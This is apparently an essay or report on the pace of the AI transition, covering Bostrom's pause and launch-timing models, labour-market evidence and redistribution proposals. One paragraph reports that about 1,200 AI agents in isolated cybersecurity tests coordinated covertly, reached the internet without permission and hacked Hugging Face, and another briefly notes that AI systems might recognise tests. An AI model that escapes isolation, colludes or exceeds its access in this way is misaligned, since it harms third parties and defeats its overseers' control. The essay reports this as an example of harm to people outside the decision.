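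*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) describes a limited pause. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced when dangerous systems were about to appear, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors could check that their biggest data centres were idle. It is easier to verify that chips are idle than that they are running only permitted work, so a short halt might be easier to police than a long-term limit on the pace of development.

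### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom also lists many ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could make things worse. Some could happen even if no government agreed to pause:

- No catastrophe follows, so people stop believing those who warned of one.
- The warnings convince governments that AI is strategically important and intensify the race.
- Some campaigners become violent, or opinion becomes too polarised for careful policy.
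- AI companies close ranks, play down the risks and push safety researchers aside.

Others could result from a pause that was badly timed or badly designed:

- It comes too early, seems pointless and makes people unwilling to pause again when it would help.
- It produces paperwork that slows useful products without reducing the real risks.
- Development continues in secret, or moves to less careful developers and less cooperative countries.
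- An exemption for national security moves the work to the military, with less public oversight and more emphasis on destructive uses.

Even a pause that stopped most development could have bad effects:

- Countries cheat on an agreement, or come into conflict over accusations of cheating.
- The economy shrinks, and people come to see life as a fight over limited resources.
- Existing AI and other dangers threaten the world for longer, without better AI to help.
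- Enforcement requires a powerful control apparatus, which moves society towards totalitarianism.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so AI advances explosively when the pause ends.
- A temporary pause becomes permanent, and people never get the benefits of superintelligence.

Bostrom considers these failures plausible but does not estimate how likely they are. He also acknowledges that a failed campaign could help, for example by attracting money for safety research. The dangers would not all occur together, since a pause that developers could easily escape is unlikely to become a permanent worldwide ban. Tighter enforcement makes escape less likely but gives the enforcers more power.

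The danger that development would move elsewhere is serious, but it depends on how far behind other developers are. A leading company with a three-month lead could pause for almost three months and still be ahead. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up. But the leading companies are only a few months apart, so a longer pause would require rivals to join. A longer pause would also become harder to enforce as better algorithms let more developers reach the same capabilities with fewer chips.

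The risk of a sudden jump in capabilities when restrictions end is a better argument against a complete halt than against pacing. Suppose governments banned new training runs for three years while algorithms continued to improve threefold each year. When the ban ended, a developer could get 27 times as much from the same chips, before counting any new ones. If governments instead limited how fast capabilities could grow, people would keep learning from each new generation of models. Keeping the limit in place would also prevent developers from using all the stored-up improvements at once.

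A time limit could make a government's power to enforce a slowdown less likely to become permanent. A law might expire after a year unless the legislature renewed it, and it could apply the same published rules to every company and include a right of appeal. These protections would not stop a government willing to ignore the law. But rapid development can also concentrate power, so someone worried about tyranny has to compare the power needed to enforce a slowdown with the power a leading company or state might gain without one.

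The timing of a pause is harder to get right. Bostrom thinks a short pause would help most after developers have built AGI but before they use it widely, because researchers could then test the actual system instead of guessing what it would be like. But outsiders might struggle to recognise that stage, and it might last less than the three months between the White House accord and its first deadline.

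## Who would bear the costs

If neither companies nor governments slow the transition, the costs of its speed would, according to the distribution premise, fall largely on people who don't choose the pace. This is almost bound to be true of the total cost, because a few thousand people set the pace and more than eight billion live with the results. But the same is true of most big decisions, including good ones. A stronger claim is that the average outsider would lose more than the average person in charge, and whether that is true depends on the kind of cost.

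### Four kinds of cost

A fast transition could take away people's work and income, harm them through misuse or accidents, weaken their bargaining power, or kill them in a catastrophe.

| Cost | Most exposed | Best protected | Who sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost work and income | People starting careers, office staff with few savings | Experienced workers, owners of shares and property | AI developers and employers |
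| Misuse and accidents | People who rely on weak health systems or badly defended computers | People with good healthcare, well-defended organisations | AI developers, though attackers choose the harm |
| Lost bargaining power | People who live by their labour alone, smaller states | Owners of capital, people who control AI | AI developers, employers and governments |
| Death in a catastrophe | Everyone | Nobody, if it kills everyone | AI developers and the governments able to stop them |

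Developers help set the pace in every case, but employers also affect it. A company may release a model that can do an accountant's work, but the accountant keeps her job until her employer decides to use it.

A testing accident at a leading AI company has already harmed another company that had no part in the decision to run the tests. Chan and colleagues describe how OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 of its agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to obtain private information.

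The harm can spread far from its origin. The 2017 WannaCry attack used a hacking tool widely reported to have come from the US National Security Agency, and it forced England's health service to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. The patients had no say in whether an American agency built such tools or in how their hospitals maintained their computers.

*AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) cites a formula from hazard analysis: risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability. An engineered virus would be the same hazard everywhere, but crowded housing would increase people's exposure to it, and a shortage of hospitals would make them more vulnerable. Treatments may also reach these people last. At the end of 2021, a year after Covid vaccinations began, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

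The stronger claim wouldn't hold if AI killed everyone, because its developers would die too, and each would lose about as much as anyone else of similar age and health. Outsiders would still make up nearly all of the dead. If 10,000 people had chosen the pace, only about one in 800,000 victims would be among them. A smaller catastrophe would spread the harm less evenly. If it disrupted the food trade, for instance, people in countries that import most of their food and can't outbid others for it would go hungry first.

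Jecker and colleagues worry that talk of extinction diverts attention from harms that are already happening, and that technology leaders who shape the ethical debate have a conflict of interest. They want the transition to be fair, especially to groups that have historically lost out. Their concerns are a good reason not to judge the harm of a rushed transition by the risk of extinction alone. But preventing extinction and making the transition fair don't always conflict, since a slower pace could give workers more time to adjust and safety researchers more time to find dangerous flaws.

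### Why speed matters even if the total change is fixed

Suppose AI eventually forces 30 million workers to change occupation, and up to 2 million of them can find new work each year. If the change takes 30 years, 1 million people need new work each year and all of them find it promptly.

If the transition takes five years, 6 million people lose their occupation each year and only 2 million find another. The backlog grows by 4 million a year until it reaches 20 million, and then takes ten more years to clear. Over the 15 years, displaced workers spend 150 million person-years out of work, an average of five years each. If they find work in the order they lost it, the last to lose their jobs wait ten years.

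| Years over which 30 million jobs go | Largest backlog | Person-years of unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 million | 150 million |
| 10 | 10 million | 75 million |
| 15 | None | None |
| 30 | None | None |

This illustration is not a forecast, but it shows that the harm depends on whether jobs disappear faster than people can find new ones. Slowing the change from five years to ten would halve the unemployment, but slowing it from 15 years to 30 would not reduce it.

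The example leaves out several things that would make a fast transition worse. Unemployed people spend less, which could reduce hiring elsewhere. AI might take over the new occupations as well. Many people would earn less in their new jobs, and others would never get a first job and so wouldn't count as displaced. On the other hand, AI might help people retrain or create new kinds of work, and some displaced workers would retire. Faster progress would also produce more output, which the example doesn't count and which could pay for generous support.

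### What happened in earlier transitions

During the British industrial revolution, workers waited decades to share in the gains. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years wages grew faster than output per worker, by 123% against 90%, but many people who had worked through the early decades didn't live to see those gains.

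Historians disagree about how fast wages grew and why. Gregory Clark's figures for building workers show faster growth than Allen's. Nicholas Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, accepts that workers' purchasing power lagged behind output, but finds that labour's share of national income changed little. The prices of the goods workers made fell relative to the prices of what they bought, and overall productivity grew only modestly. If Crafts is right, the period is a poor example of machines transferring income from workers to owners, but it still shows that a country can grow richer for decades while most workers gain little. Some workers did much worse than average, such as handloom weavers, whose pay collapsed as power looms spread.

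A more recent case, with better data, is the rapid growth of imports from China after 2000, which put many American factories out of business. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues (2016), in *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s*, estimated that competition from these imports eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011. The losses were small relative to a national workforce of well over 100 million, but they were heavy in the places where the factories stood.

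David Autor, David Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Places versus People*, followed the affected places and workers separately until 2019. Total employment in those places more than recovered after 2010. But most of the new jobs, often in lower-paid services, went to young adults or immigrants. Former factory workers rarely took these jobs, and as a group they never fully recovered their lost earnings. Many stayed in the same places as they grew old. A recovery in an area's employment figures can therefore hide lasting losses for the people who bore the original shock.

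Meanwhile, people all over the country could buy cheaper goods. *Trade and Labor Market Dynamics* (Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro, 2019) calculated that the United States gained about 0.2% overall. The winners could in principle have compensated the losers, but government payments replaced only a small part of the lost earnings.

Office workers displaced by AI may have more options nearby than factory workers displaced by imports did, because office jobs are spread across cities with many employers, whereas a furniture town might have had only one industry. But imports eliminated at most about 200,000 jobs a year, and the five-year example above has 30 times that number.

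### What the 2026 labour data show

Economists call an occupation exposed if AI could do many of its tasks or help with them. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) divided US occupations into five groups by exposure and followed employment in each, using records from the payroll company ADP. The main sample covers the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month.

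The sample showed no widespread job losses. Between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and June 2026, total employment grew by about 6%, and even the group most exposed to AI grew by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employment of young people fell mostly because employers hired fewer of them, not because they dismissed more, and it fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks.

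AI may not be the cause of the gap. After an earlier version of the study reported a gap of 16%, Iscenko and Millet (2026) argued that the diagnosis of AI as the cause was flawed. Higher interest rates are one alternative explanation, but the gap kept growing long after rates peaked, and it remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for each occupation's sensitivity to rates. Other doubts are harder to dismiss. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI, and national surveys show a smaller gap than ADP's records do. The three economists describe the gap but don't claim to prove that AI caused it. A policy brief from SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on youth hiring in the US and the UK.

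The French evidence is similar. *Generative AI*, a paper by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that France's central bank published in October 2026, combined administrative records of hiring and departures with a survey of how firms use AI. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 in the most exposed occupations fell by 28% between November 2022 and March 2026, compared with 7.5% in the least exposed. That meant about 75,000 fewer hires a year. Departures from permanent jobs also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed. People who already had permanent jobs kept them for longer, which left fewer openings for others. Total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

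The Canadian evidence for blaming AI is weaker. Tahsin Mehdi and Marc Frenette of Statistics Canada found in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not AI could replace much of the work. Growth was weaker for workers aged 15 to 29 and for those without a bachelor's degree, according to Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce*. MoneySense covered a later Statistics Canada study of hiring under the headline *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. CSLS (2026), a Canadian research centre, found that the weakness in youth employment was concentrated among teenagers, whose unemployment rate had passed 20% by mid-2026. Teenagers work more often in shops and restaurants than in the office jobs that AI threatens most,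 so something other than AI was probably hurting them.

Some evidence instead links AI use to rising employment. In a survey of euro-area firms, Banque de France (2026) found that manufacturing and service firms that used AI more heavily tended to expect faster employment growth. Aghion, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand*, found that French firms that adopted AI between 2017 and 2020 went on to employ more people. But successful firms may be more likely both to use AI and to hire, and the 2025 study covers a period before generative AI. Genre and Parpais reported in early 2026 that French firms, in a survey of some 7,000, expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) still describes the overall effect as uncertain.

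The largest estimates of missing jobs come from the Burning Glass Institute, an American research organisation. Its chief economist, Gad Levanon, studied core white-collar industries that account for more than 40% of US GDP and about 20% of employment. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reported that employment in these industries had fallen by 1.9% since November 2022, while private employment elsewhere had risen by 4.1%. Output in the white-collar industries kept growing. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon extended their 2015–2019 employment growth of 1.9% a year to 2026 and found employment about 3 million below that path, mainly because companies hadn't created jobs rather than because of layoffs. A report by the institute and RAISE US in November put the shortfall in white-collar jobs at 1.5 million.

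Such totals depend heavily on the assumed trend. If Levanon's industries would have grown by 1% a year without AI, the shortfall would be under 1 million. High interest rates or overhiring during the pandemic could also explain part of the shortfall.

There is stronger evidence about who is being hurt in the job market than about whether AI is the cause. In several countries, hiring has fallen more than dismissals have risen. Bank of Canada researchers found that unemployed people in occupations highly exposed to AI had more trouble finding work, while people employed in those occupations lost or left their jobs at about the same rate as other workers. An Irish government report, described in Gizmodo's *AI is starting to show an impact in early career jobs*, also found that the adjustment came mainly through reduced hiring. Companies tend to cut hiring first in any downturn, so this pattern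 alone doesn't show that AI is responsible. But it suggests that if AI reduces the demand for office workers, people looking for their first job will be hurt first.

Women may also bear more than their share of the costs. *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l’IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that women hold nearly 63% of the 4.5 million jobs in France most exposed to AI, but only 49.5% of all jobs. Exposure doesn't measure hardship, however, since a well-paid lawyer with savings can cope with losing a job better than a secretary without savings. Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre (2026), whose work Brookings highlights in *Research on AI and the labor market*, accounted for workers' savings, age, skills and local job markets. They estimated that about 6 million Americans were both highly exposed and poorly placed to adapt, most of them women in clerical and administrative jobs.

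### Lost bargaining power

People who keep their jobs can also lose out if their employers need them less. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI system that does a junior employee's work better for $10,000 a year. The employee can no longer demand a $50,000 salary by threatening to leave, even if the manager would prefer to keep a person.

Drago and Laine expect large companies to adopt AI systems from the bottom up. A company would first hire fewer junior staff, then stop hiring them, and use a recession or a bad quarter as the occasion for layoffs. As AI improves, the cuts would move up through management. Junior hiring has fallen since then, which fits the first step but doesn't confirm the later ones, because most of the evidence shows experienced workers keeping their jobs. Drago and Laine acknowledge that regulation, unions, high costs and cautious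 managers could slow the process, and that some senior jobs rely on prestige or personal relationships.

Wages could fall if AI greatly increased the supply of labour, because machines and computing power would become the scarce resource and their owners could claim more of the income. Landowners could also claim more, since the supply of land is nearly fixed. AI systems don't need to eat, so competition could push the price of some work below what a person needs to live on. In one economic model that Drago and Laine cite, wages eventually collapse as AI takes over every task. In another version of the model, where AI can't do some tasks, wages fall sharply and later recover.

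People without savings or property are the most exposed, because their labour is all they have to bargain with. Drago and Laine also fear that social mobility would stop, since talented people from poor families could no longer rise by doing valuable work. People who own shares or land before the transition are much better protected. Doctors and judges are too, for a while, because the law requires a human to make some of their decisions.

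States can lose bargaining power as well. Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion might turn one state's modest military lead into a decisive one. Citizens of weaker states would then have less influence, even if their own democracies were strong. Over a longer period, almost everyone could lose influence, as in gradual disempowerment.

### Poor countries

A smaller share of workers in poor countries do work that today's AI can do. *Generative AI and Jobs* (2025), by the International Labour Organization and Poland's NASK institute, found that 34% of jobs in high-income countries were exposed to generative AI to some degree, compared with 11% in low-income countries. The direct loss of jobs may therefore be smaller in poor countries at first.

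AI could close off a route out of poverty. Countries have often grown richer by selling the work of people paid less than workers elsewhere, first in factories and later in call centres and back offices. In the Philippines, about 1.8 million people work in outsourcing. If AI does this work more cheaply, they lose their jobs, and countries that hoped to follow the Philippines lose that way to grow richer. Neither group had a say in how quickly companies in California developed the technology, and their governments have less money for unemployment benefits than richer countries do.

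Poor countries may also gain less from AI. *The Global Impact of AI*, a 2025 International Monetary Fund paper by Eugenio Cerutti and colleagues, estimated that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. Poor countries have fewer jobs where AI is useful, and less of the infrastructure and training needed to use it. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025*, published in January 2026, estimated that 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI, compared with 14.1% in the Global South. The gap had grown over the previous six months.

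The boom in AI data centres is already making phones more expensive, because the centres need large amounts of memory and chipmakers have committed much of their capacity to supplying them. The market researcher IDC expects the average price of a smartphone to rise by about 29%, as Android Authority reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). IDC also expects shipments of phones priced under $200 to fall by two thirds, from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027.

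For many people in poor countries, a cheap phone is the only way to get online, use a bank or talk to an AI model. Some will keep an old phone or buy a used one, and new factories should eventually ease the memory shortage. Even so, buyers in Lagos or Dhaka are paying more for phones because of an AI race they have no say in. Slowing the construction of data centres could limit this harm without slowing research on better algorithms.

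AI could also help poor countries more than rich ones in some respects, because medical advice is more useful in a village without a doctor than in a city with many. Robert Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 patient visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians who had an AI assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The study didn't find a statistically significant difference in how patients said they felt afterwards, and OpenAI helped run it. But if such tools work, delaying them would harm people who are also badly placed to cope with a rushed transition.

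These people have had little influence on the rules for AI. Jecker and colleagues cite a 2019 review of 84 documents on AI ethics, in which the United States and Britain accounted for more than a third of the principles, and African and South American countries were not represented. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, found in its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, took no part in the major international discussions of AI governance.

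### Who would receive the gains

At first the gains would go mainly to people who own AI companies, chips, data centres, and the land and power plants needed to run them. In the United States, the richest tenth of households own roughly nine tenths of household-held shares. Customers everywhere would also benefit if competition made AI cheap, and some of the most valuable results, such as a cure for a disease, could eventually spread worldwide. Those benefits would not necessarily reach the people who lose their jobs. Money also can't make up for death, and a payment that a government can cancel can't restore lost bargaining power.

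A windfall commitment is a company's promise to give away part of any enormous future profits. *The Windfall Clause* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020) proposed that companies make the promise early, while such profits are unlikely and so it costs them little. In the paper's example, a company pays nothing on profits up to 0.1% of the world's annual output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1% of output, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that.

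World output is about $120 trillion a year. A company that made a profit of 2% of that, or $2.4 trillion, would owe about $250 billion under this scale. That profit is far more than any company has ever made. Divided equally, the $250 billion would be about $30 for each person in the world, or $300 each if it went only to the poorest tenth.

Money from a windfall commitment could reach people in every country because a company, unlike a government, has no particular duty to spend it at home. But the commitment pays out only if one company makes very large profits, and it would pay much less if ten companies shared those profits or competition passed the gains to customers. Someone would also have to enforce it. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns so that its nonprofit parent would receive any excess, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025 and gave the nonprofit a stake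 of about a quarter of the company instead.

A public wealth fund holds shares on behalf of a government's people. Alaska has invested part of its oil revenue since the 1970s and pays every eligible resident a yearly dividend, which was $1,000 in 2025. A country could do the same with shares in AI companies, so that if its citizens lost income from work, they would gain some from the shares. Norway's fund already owns shares in thousands of foreign companies, so Norway doesn't need to develop AI itself to receive some of the profits.

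But Norway had oil money to invest. A country that struggles to pay its teachers can't buy a large stake in the world's most valuable companies, and an American fund would presumably pay Americans. For everyone to get a share, the leading countries or companies would have to give shares to an international fund, and governments would have to agree on who ran it.

Cash transfers would be the simplest way to reach people abroad. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger et al., 2022) studied a programme that gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in Kenya. Each dollar increased local economic activity by about $2.50, neighbours who received nothing also benefited, and prices hardly rose. A charity could therefore deliver the money through mobile payments if someone provided it.

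Voters in rich countries have not been eager to give money to poor ones. According to the OECD, donor countries gave 0.33% of their national income in aid in 2024, less than half the UN target of 0.7%, and the organisation expected aid to fall by a further 9% to 17% in 2025. Poor countries could try to tax foreign AI companies, but the US government has threatened tariffs against countries that tax its technology companies. Taxpayers in rich countries might be more generous if AI made them much richer, though past growth has not had that effect.

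All three schemes share out money after people have lost their jobs. In *Steering Technological Progress* (2026), the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz ask whether governments could instead encourage inventions that raise demand for workers, especially poorly paid ones. For example, a tool that helps nursing assistants do some of a nurse's tasks might raise the assistants' wages, while one that replaces the assistants would lower them. Governments could favour the first kind through research grants, taxes or their own purchases.

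Korinek and Stiglitz find that steering technology towards workers is most valuable when governments are bad at redistributing income. As AI makes labour less valuable, the case for steering at first grows stronger. But once labour has lost enough value, it makes more sense to let machines do the work and to share the income directly. A fast transition could end the period when steering helps before governments have designed the taxes and grants needed to share the income.

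The approach also depends on which workers a government wants to help. An American programme might favour AI that makes American customer-service staff more productive, and companies might then need fewer call centres in Manila. Poor countries have weak systems for redistributing income, so by Korinek and Stiglitz's reasoning they have the most to gain from inventions that suit their workers. But they do little of the research that determines what gets invented. They could adapt openly available models to local needs, or pool their money to buy tools for village clinics and small farms. Either would give them some influence over how they use AI, but not over how fast the leading companies develop it.

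## The argument that a high risk is worth accepting

Bostrom lists ways a pause could backfire, and he also argues that superintelligence could be worth even a high risk of killing everyone, because without it everyone alive today will die anyway. The people least able to cope with a rushed transition may also have the most to gain from an early one, because many of them will die younger than most people if nothing changes.

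If he is right, the imposition premise looks much weaker. People usually object to imposed risks because those risks are bad for them, and an early launch might be good for most of the people it endangered.

### A dangerous operation

About 170,000 people die every day. Some critics compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for nothing. Bostrom compares it instead to surgery for severe heart disease. The operation could kill the patient today. Without it, the patient is unlikely to die on any given day but can expect to live only a few more months. If the operation succeeds, the patient gains many years in better health. The patient could also wait for a more skilful surgeon, but might die first.

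Bostrom thinks superintelligence, if it did what people wanted, could cure all diseases and restore old people to youthful health. He judges the risk of building it on a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He says his calculations do not by themselves support any particular policy.

### Now or never

Bostrom first supposes that people can launch superintelligence now or never. If they never do, the average person has about 40 years left. If they launch it successfully, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the rate for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, and people live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once.

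With a risk of failure x, launching gives people an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 more years. That is more than 40 as long as x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. The general condition for preferring "now" to "never" is:

x < 1 − (q0·m1)/(q1·m0)

Here m0 is the yearly death rate without superintelligence, and m1 is the rate after a successful launch. The quality of a year of life is q0 before the launch and q1 after it. At a constant death rate, life expectancy is one divided by that rate, so m0 is 1/40 and m1 is 1/1,400. If q0 and q1 are equal, the condition gives 97% again.

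The result depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence raised average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If all 60 years were also twice as good, it would be 67%.

The 97% figure is also high because the only alternative considered is never launching. A patient certain to die without an operation might accept terrible odds, but not if they could wait a year for a much safer operation.

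### How long to wait

Safety research could make a later launch less dangerous, but some people would die waiting for it. A simplified version of Bostrom's model illustrates this tradeoff. Suppose that a launch today would carry a 50% risk of killing everyone, and that this risk falls continuously at 10% a year, halving about every seven years. Suppose also that people care only about surviving until a successful launch, because they would live far more years after it than before it.

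The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to m0/(k + m0), where m0 is the yearly death rate and k is the rate of safety progress. For someone with 40 years left, that is 0.025/(0.1 + 0.025), or 20%. At that point, waiting another year would cut the risk by a tenth, or two percentage points. But the person would also have a 2.5% chance of dying during the year and missing a launch that had an 80% chance of success, a loss of two points that cancels the gain. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only while the risk is above 20%.

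| Whose survival counts | Yearly risk while waiting | Launch when AI risk reaches | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person with 10 years left | 10% | 50% | None |
| A person with 40 years left | 2.5% | 20% | About 9 years |
| A person with 60 years left | 1.7% | 14% | About 12.5 years |
| Humanity as a whole | 0.1% | 1% | About 39 years |

The last row shows the kind of case that Binder modelled in 2021, in work that Bostrom cites. Binder asked when to launch if the aim is for humanity to survive and the danger in waiting is that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered virus, causes extinction first. The table assumes that this background risk is 0.1% a year. The mathematics is the same as for an individual, and the delay is longer only because humanity is much less likely to die out in a given year than a person is to die.

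No date suits everyone, as the chances of reaching a successful launch show:

| Launch date | Person with 10 years left | Person with 40 years left | Person with 60 years left | Humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| In 9 years | 32% | 64% | 69% | 79% |
| In 39 years | 2% | 37% | 52% | 95% |

Waiting 39 years instead of nine would therefore greatly improve humanity's chances of survival but leave nearly everyone now alive much worse off. At today's rate, about 560 million people would die in nine years and 2.4 billion in 39. These deaths are the main harm from delay, and supporters of a slower transition have to account for them.

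The difference between the thresholds also means that safety research could backfire. Suppose a new technique cut the risk from 25% to 15%. That would still be far too high for humanity as a whole, but low enough for a developer who had 40 years left to live and cared only about living to see a successful launch. The developer might then launch when they would otherwise have waited.

Assuming a constant death rate overstates how many people would die during a short wait. If people have 40 years left on average and die at a constant rate, 2.5% of them die each year. The actual figure for the world's population is only about 0.75%, because most people die old. At 0.75%, the same formula gives a delay of nearly 20 years instead of nine. The best delay for the people alive today would be somewhat shorter, since their death rate will rise as they age. Bostrom's full model has the same weakness,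 so his delays are probably too short for the average person.

### Valuing a very long life

The full model also counts the years people live before the launch, but this makes little difference. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, Bostrom finds that the best delay is 9.4 years.

Both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch. Suppose the risk starts at 50%. If it falls by only 1% a year, waiting helps so little that the best choice is to launch at once. If it falls by 50% a year, the best delay is 3.9 years, and if it falls by 99% a year, about one year. The best delay is longest at rates in between, especially when the starting risk is high.

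The results so far assume that a year of life a thousand years from now is worth as much as next year. Many people care less about the distant future. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the value of a year halves about every 23 years. The 1,400 years after a successful launch are worth as much as 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 years without one are worth 18. The highest risk at which "now" beats "never" falls from 97% to 44%.

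Discounting the future also makes waiting more attractive, because people who put less value on the later years of a long life lose less by postponing it. Waiting becomes less attractive if life would be better after the launch. If the improvement is large enough, discounting becomes a reason to hurry, because impatient people want the better life to start soon.

Bostrom also allows for risk aversion. Few people would toss a coin to decide whether to double their remaining years or die immediately, although on average they would lose nothing and might gain. He uses an estimate from health economics of how quickly extra years lose value. Without discounting, it would make 1,400 years about 14 times as valuable as 40, instead of 35 times. The table adds each assumption to the ones above it:

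| Assumptions | Risk starts at 20%, falls 10% a year | Risk starts at 50%, falls 10% a year | Risk starts at 50%, falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | Launch now |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | Launch now | 6.7 years | Launch now |
| Risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

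In the middle column, where safety research makes steady progress, the best time to launch changes by only a few years. In the last column, where progress is slow, it ranges from now to 29 years from now, so the choice depends heavily on how people value the future.

The risks at launch remain high even when the model includes risk aversion. In the middle column, people who waited 8.4 years would still launch with a 21% chance of killing everyone, and in the last column they would launch with a 48% chance.

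The estimate of risk aversion comes from research on how people value ordinary life spans, and nobody has evidence about how they would value an extra thousand years. Someone who thought a 1,400-year life only twice as good as a 40-year one would never accept a risk above 50%, however little progress safety research made.

### Hurry first, then pause

Safety research might go faster once researchers had AGI to study and to help them. Bostrom supposes that the risk would fall at a rate of 70% a year for about the first four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. If AGI existed today with a 50% risk, the best plan would be to wait about 16 months, by which time the risk would have fallen to 26%. With a starting risk of 5%, the best wait would be about four months, and with 80%, a little over six years.

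Under these assumptions it can be worth reaching AGI sooner and then pausing before launch, an approach Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose AGI would normally arrive in ten years, and the risk is 20% today and falls by 5% a year until then. If people waited the ten years and then paused for four months, they would launch at a risk of about 8%. If they could instead build AGI immediately and pause for 16 months, they would launch at about 10%. Nearly nine years of waiting would reduce the risk by only about two percentage points, so the early launch is better in Bostrom's model.

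The case for hurrying depends on assumed rates of progress and on whether people could stop once they had AGI. If the steering premise is true, hurrying might take away their ability to pause when Bostrom thinks a pause would help most. A 16-month pause would also need rivals to join.

With tests, people could follow a rule for when to launch instead of pausing for a fixed time. In another version of the model, people don't know how dangerous the system is, so they start by treating seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely. They test the system each time safety work has reduced the risk by another fifth. A system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe fails a given test 20% of the time, so the tests are good at exposing very dangerous systems but poor at telling a 10% risk from a 20% one.

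Launching soon after good test results and waiting after bad ones works slightly better than the best fixed pause. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 23% to 21%. In another, it shortens the wait by two years and raises the risk slightly. Real tests might be less useful than the simulated ones if AI systems recognise them. Bostrom also notes that tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

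### Old, sick and poor people

Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or unhappy should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young, healthy and content. A healthy 20-year-old can wait decades for a safer launch, but a 75-year-old with cancer probably can't. Someone whose life is miserable also has less to lose and more to gain than someone who is comfortable.

This creates a conflict of interest different from the one in the distribution premise. If the people who decide are neither very old nor very sick, waiting for decades may suit them but harm others who can't wait that long. Bostrom warns that when the date arrives, new healthy decision-makers might have their own reasons to wait. But he acknowledges that some people may want to hurry for glory, profit or influence.

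A prioritarian view gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off. Bostrom argues that it favours an early launch, since the worse off tend to be the people who would benefit most from one. People in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, because their life expectancy is much lower, even though their populations are younger.

How much a prioritarian should hurry also depends on what makes someone well off in terms of years. Bostrom considers four answers:

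| What makes a person better off | Who gets extra weight | Effect on the best launch date |
|---|---|---|
| Having more years left | Old and sick people | Earlier |
| Having already lived more years | Young people | Later |
| Having a longer life in total | People who will die young, or have missed out on medical progress | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
| Reaching about 70, after which more years add little | Young people | Much later |

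He rejects the second answer with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a disease that will kill them at 30, and a single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong to prefer the 10-year-old just because he has lived fewer years. The third answer treats them equally, since both would otherwise live to 30. In rich countries it favours people around 80 over children, because children can expect decades of medical progress. In poor countries the result is less clear, because many children die very young.

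The fourth answer, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", weakens the case for speed the most. If it is right, extra centuries are worth much less, and a failed launch would take far more from the young than from the old. Bostrom replies that people value extra years less after 70 because those years now often bring illness and loneliness, which superintelligence could cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month out of a year of life in exchange for excellent health.

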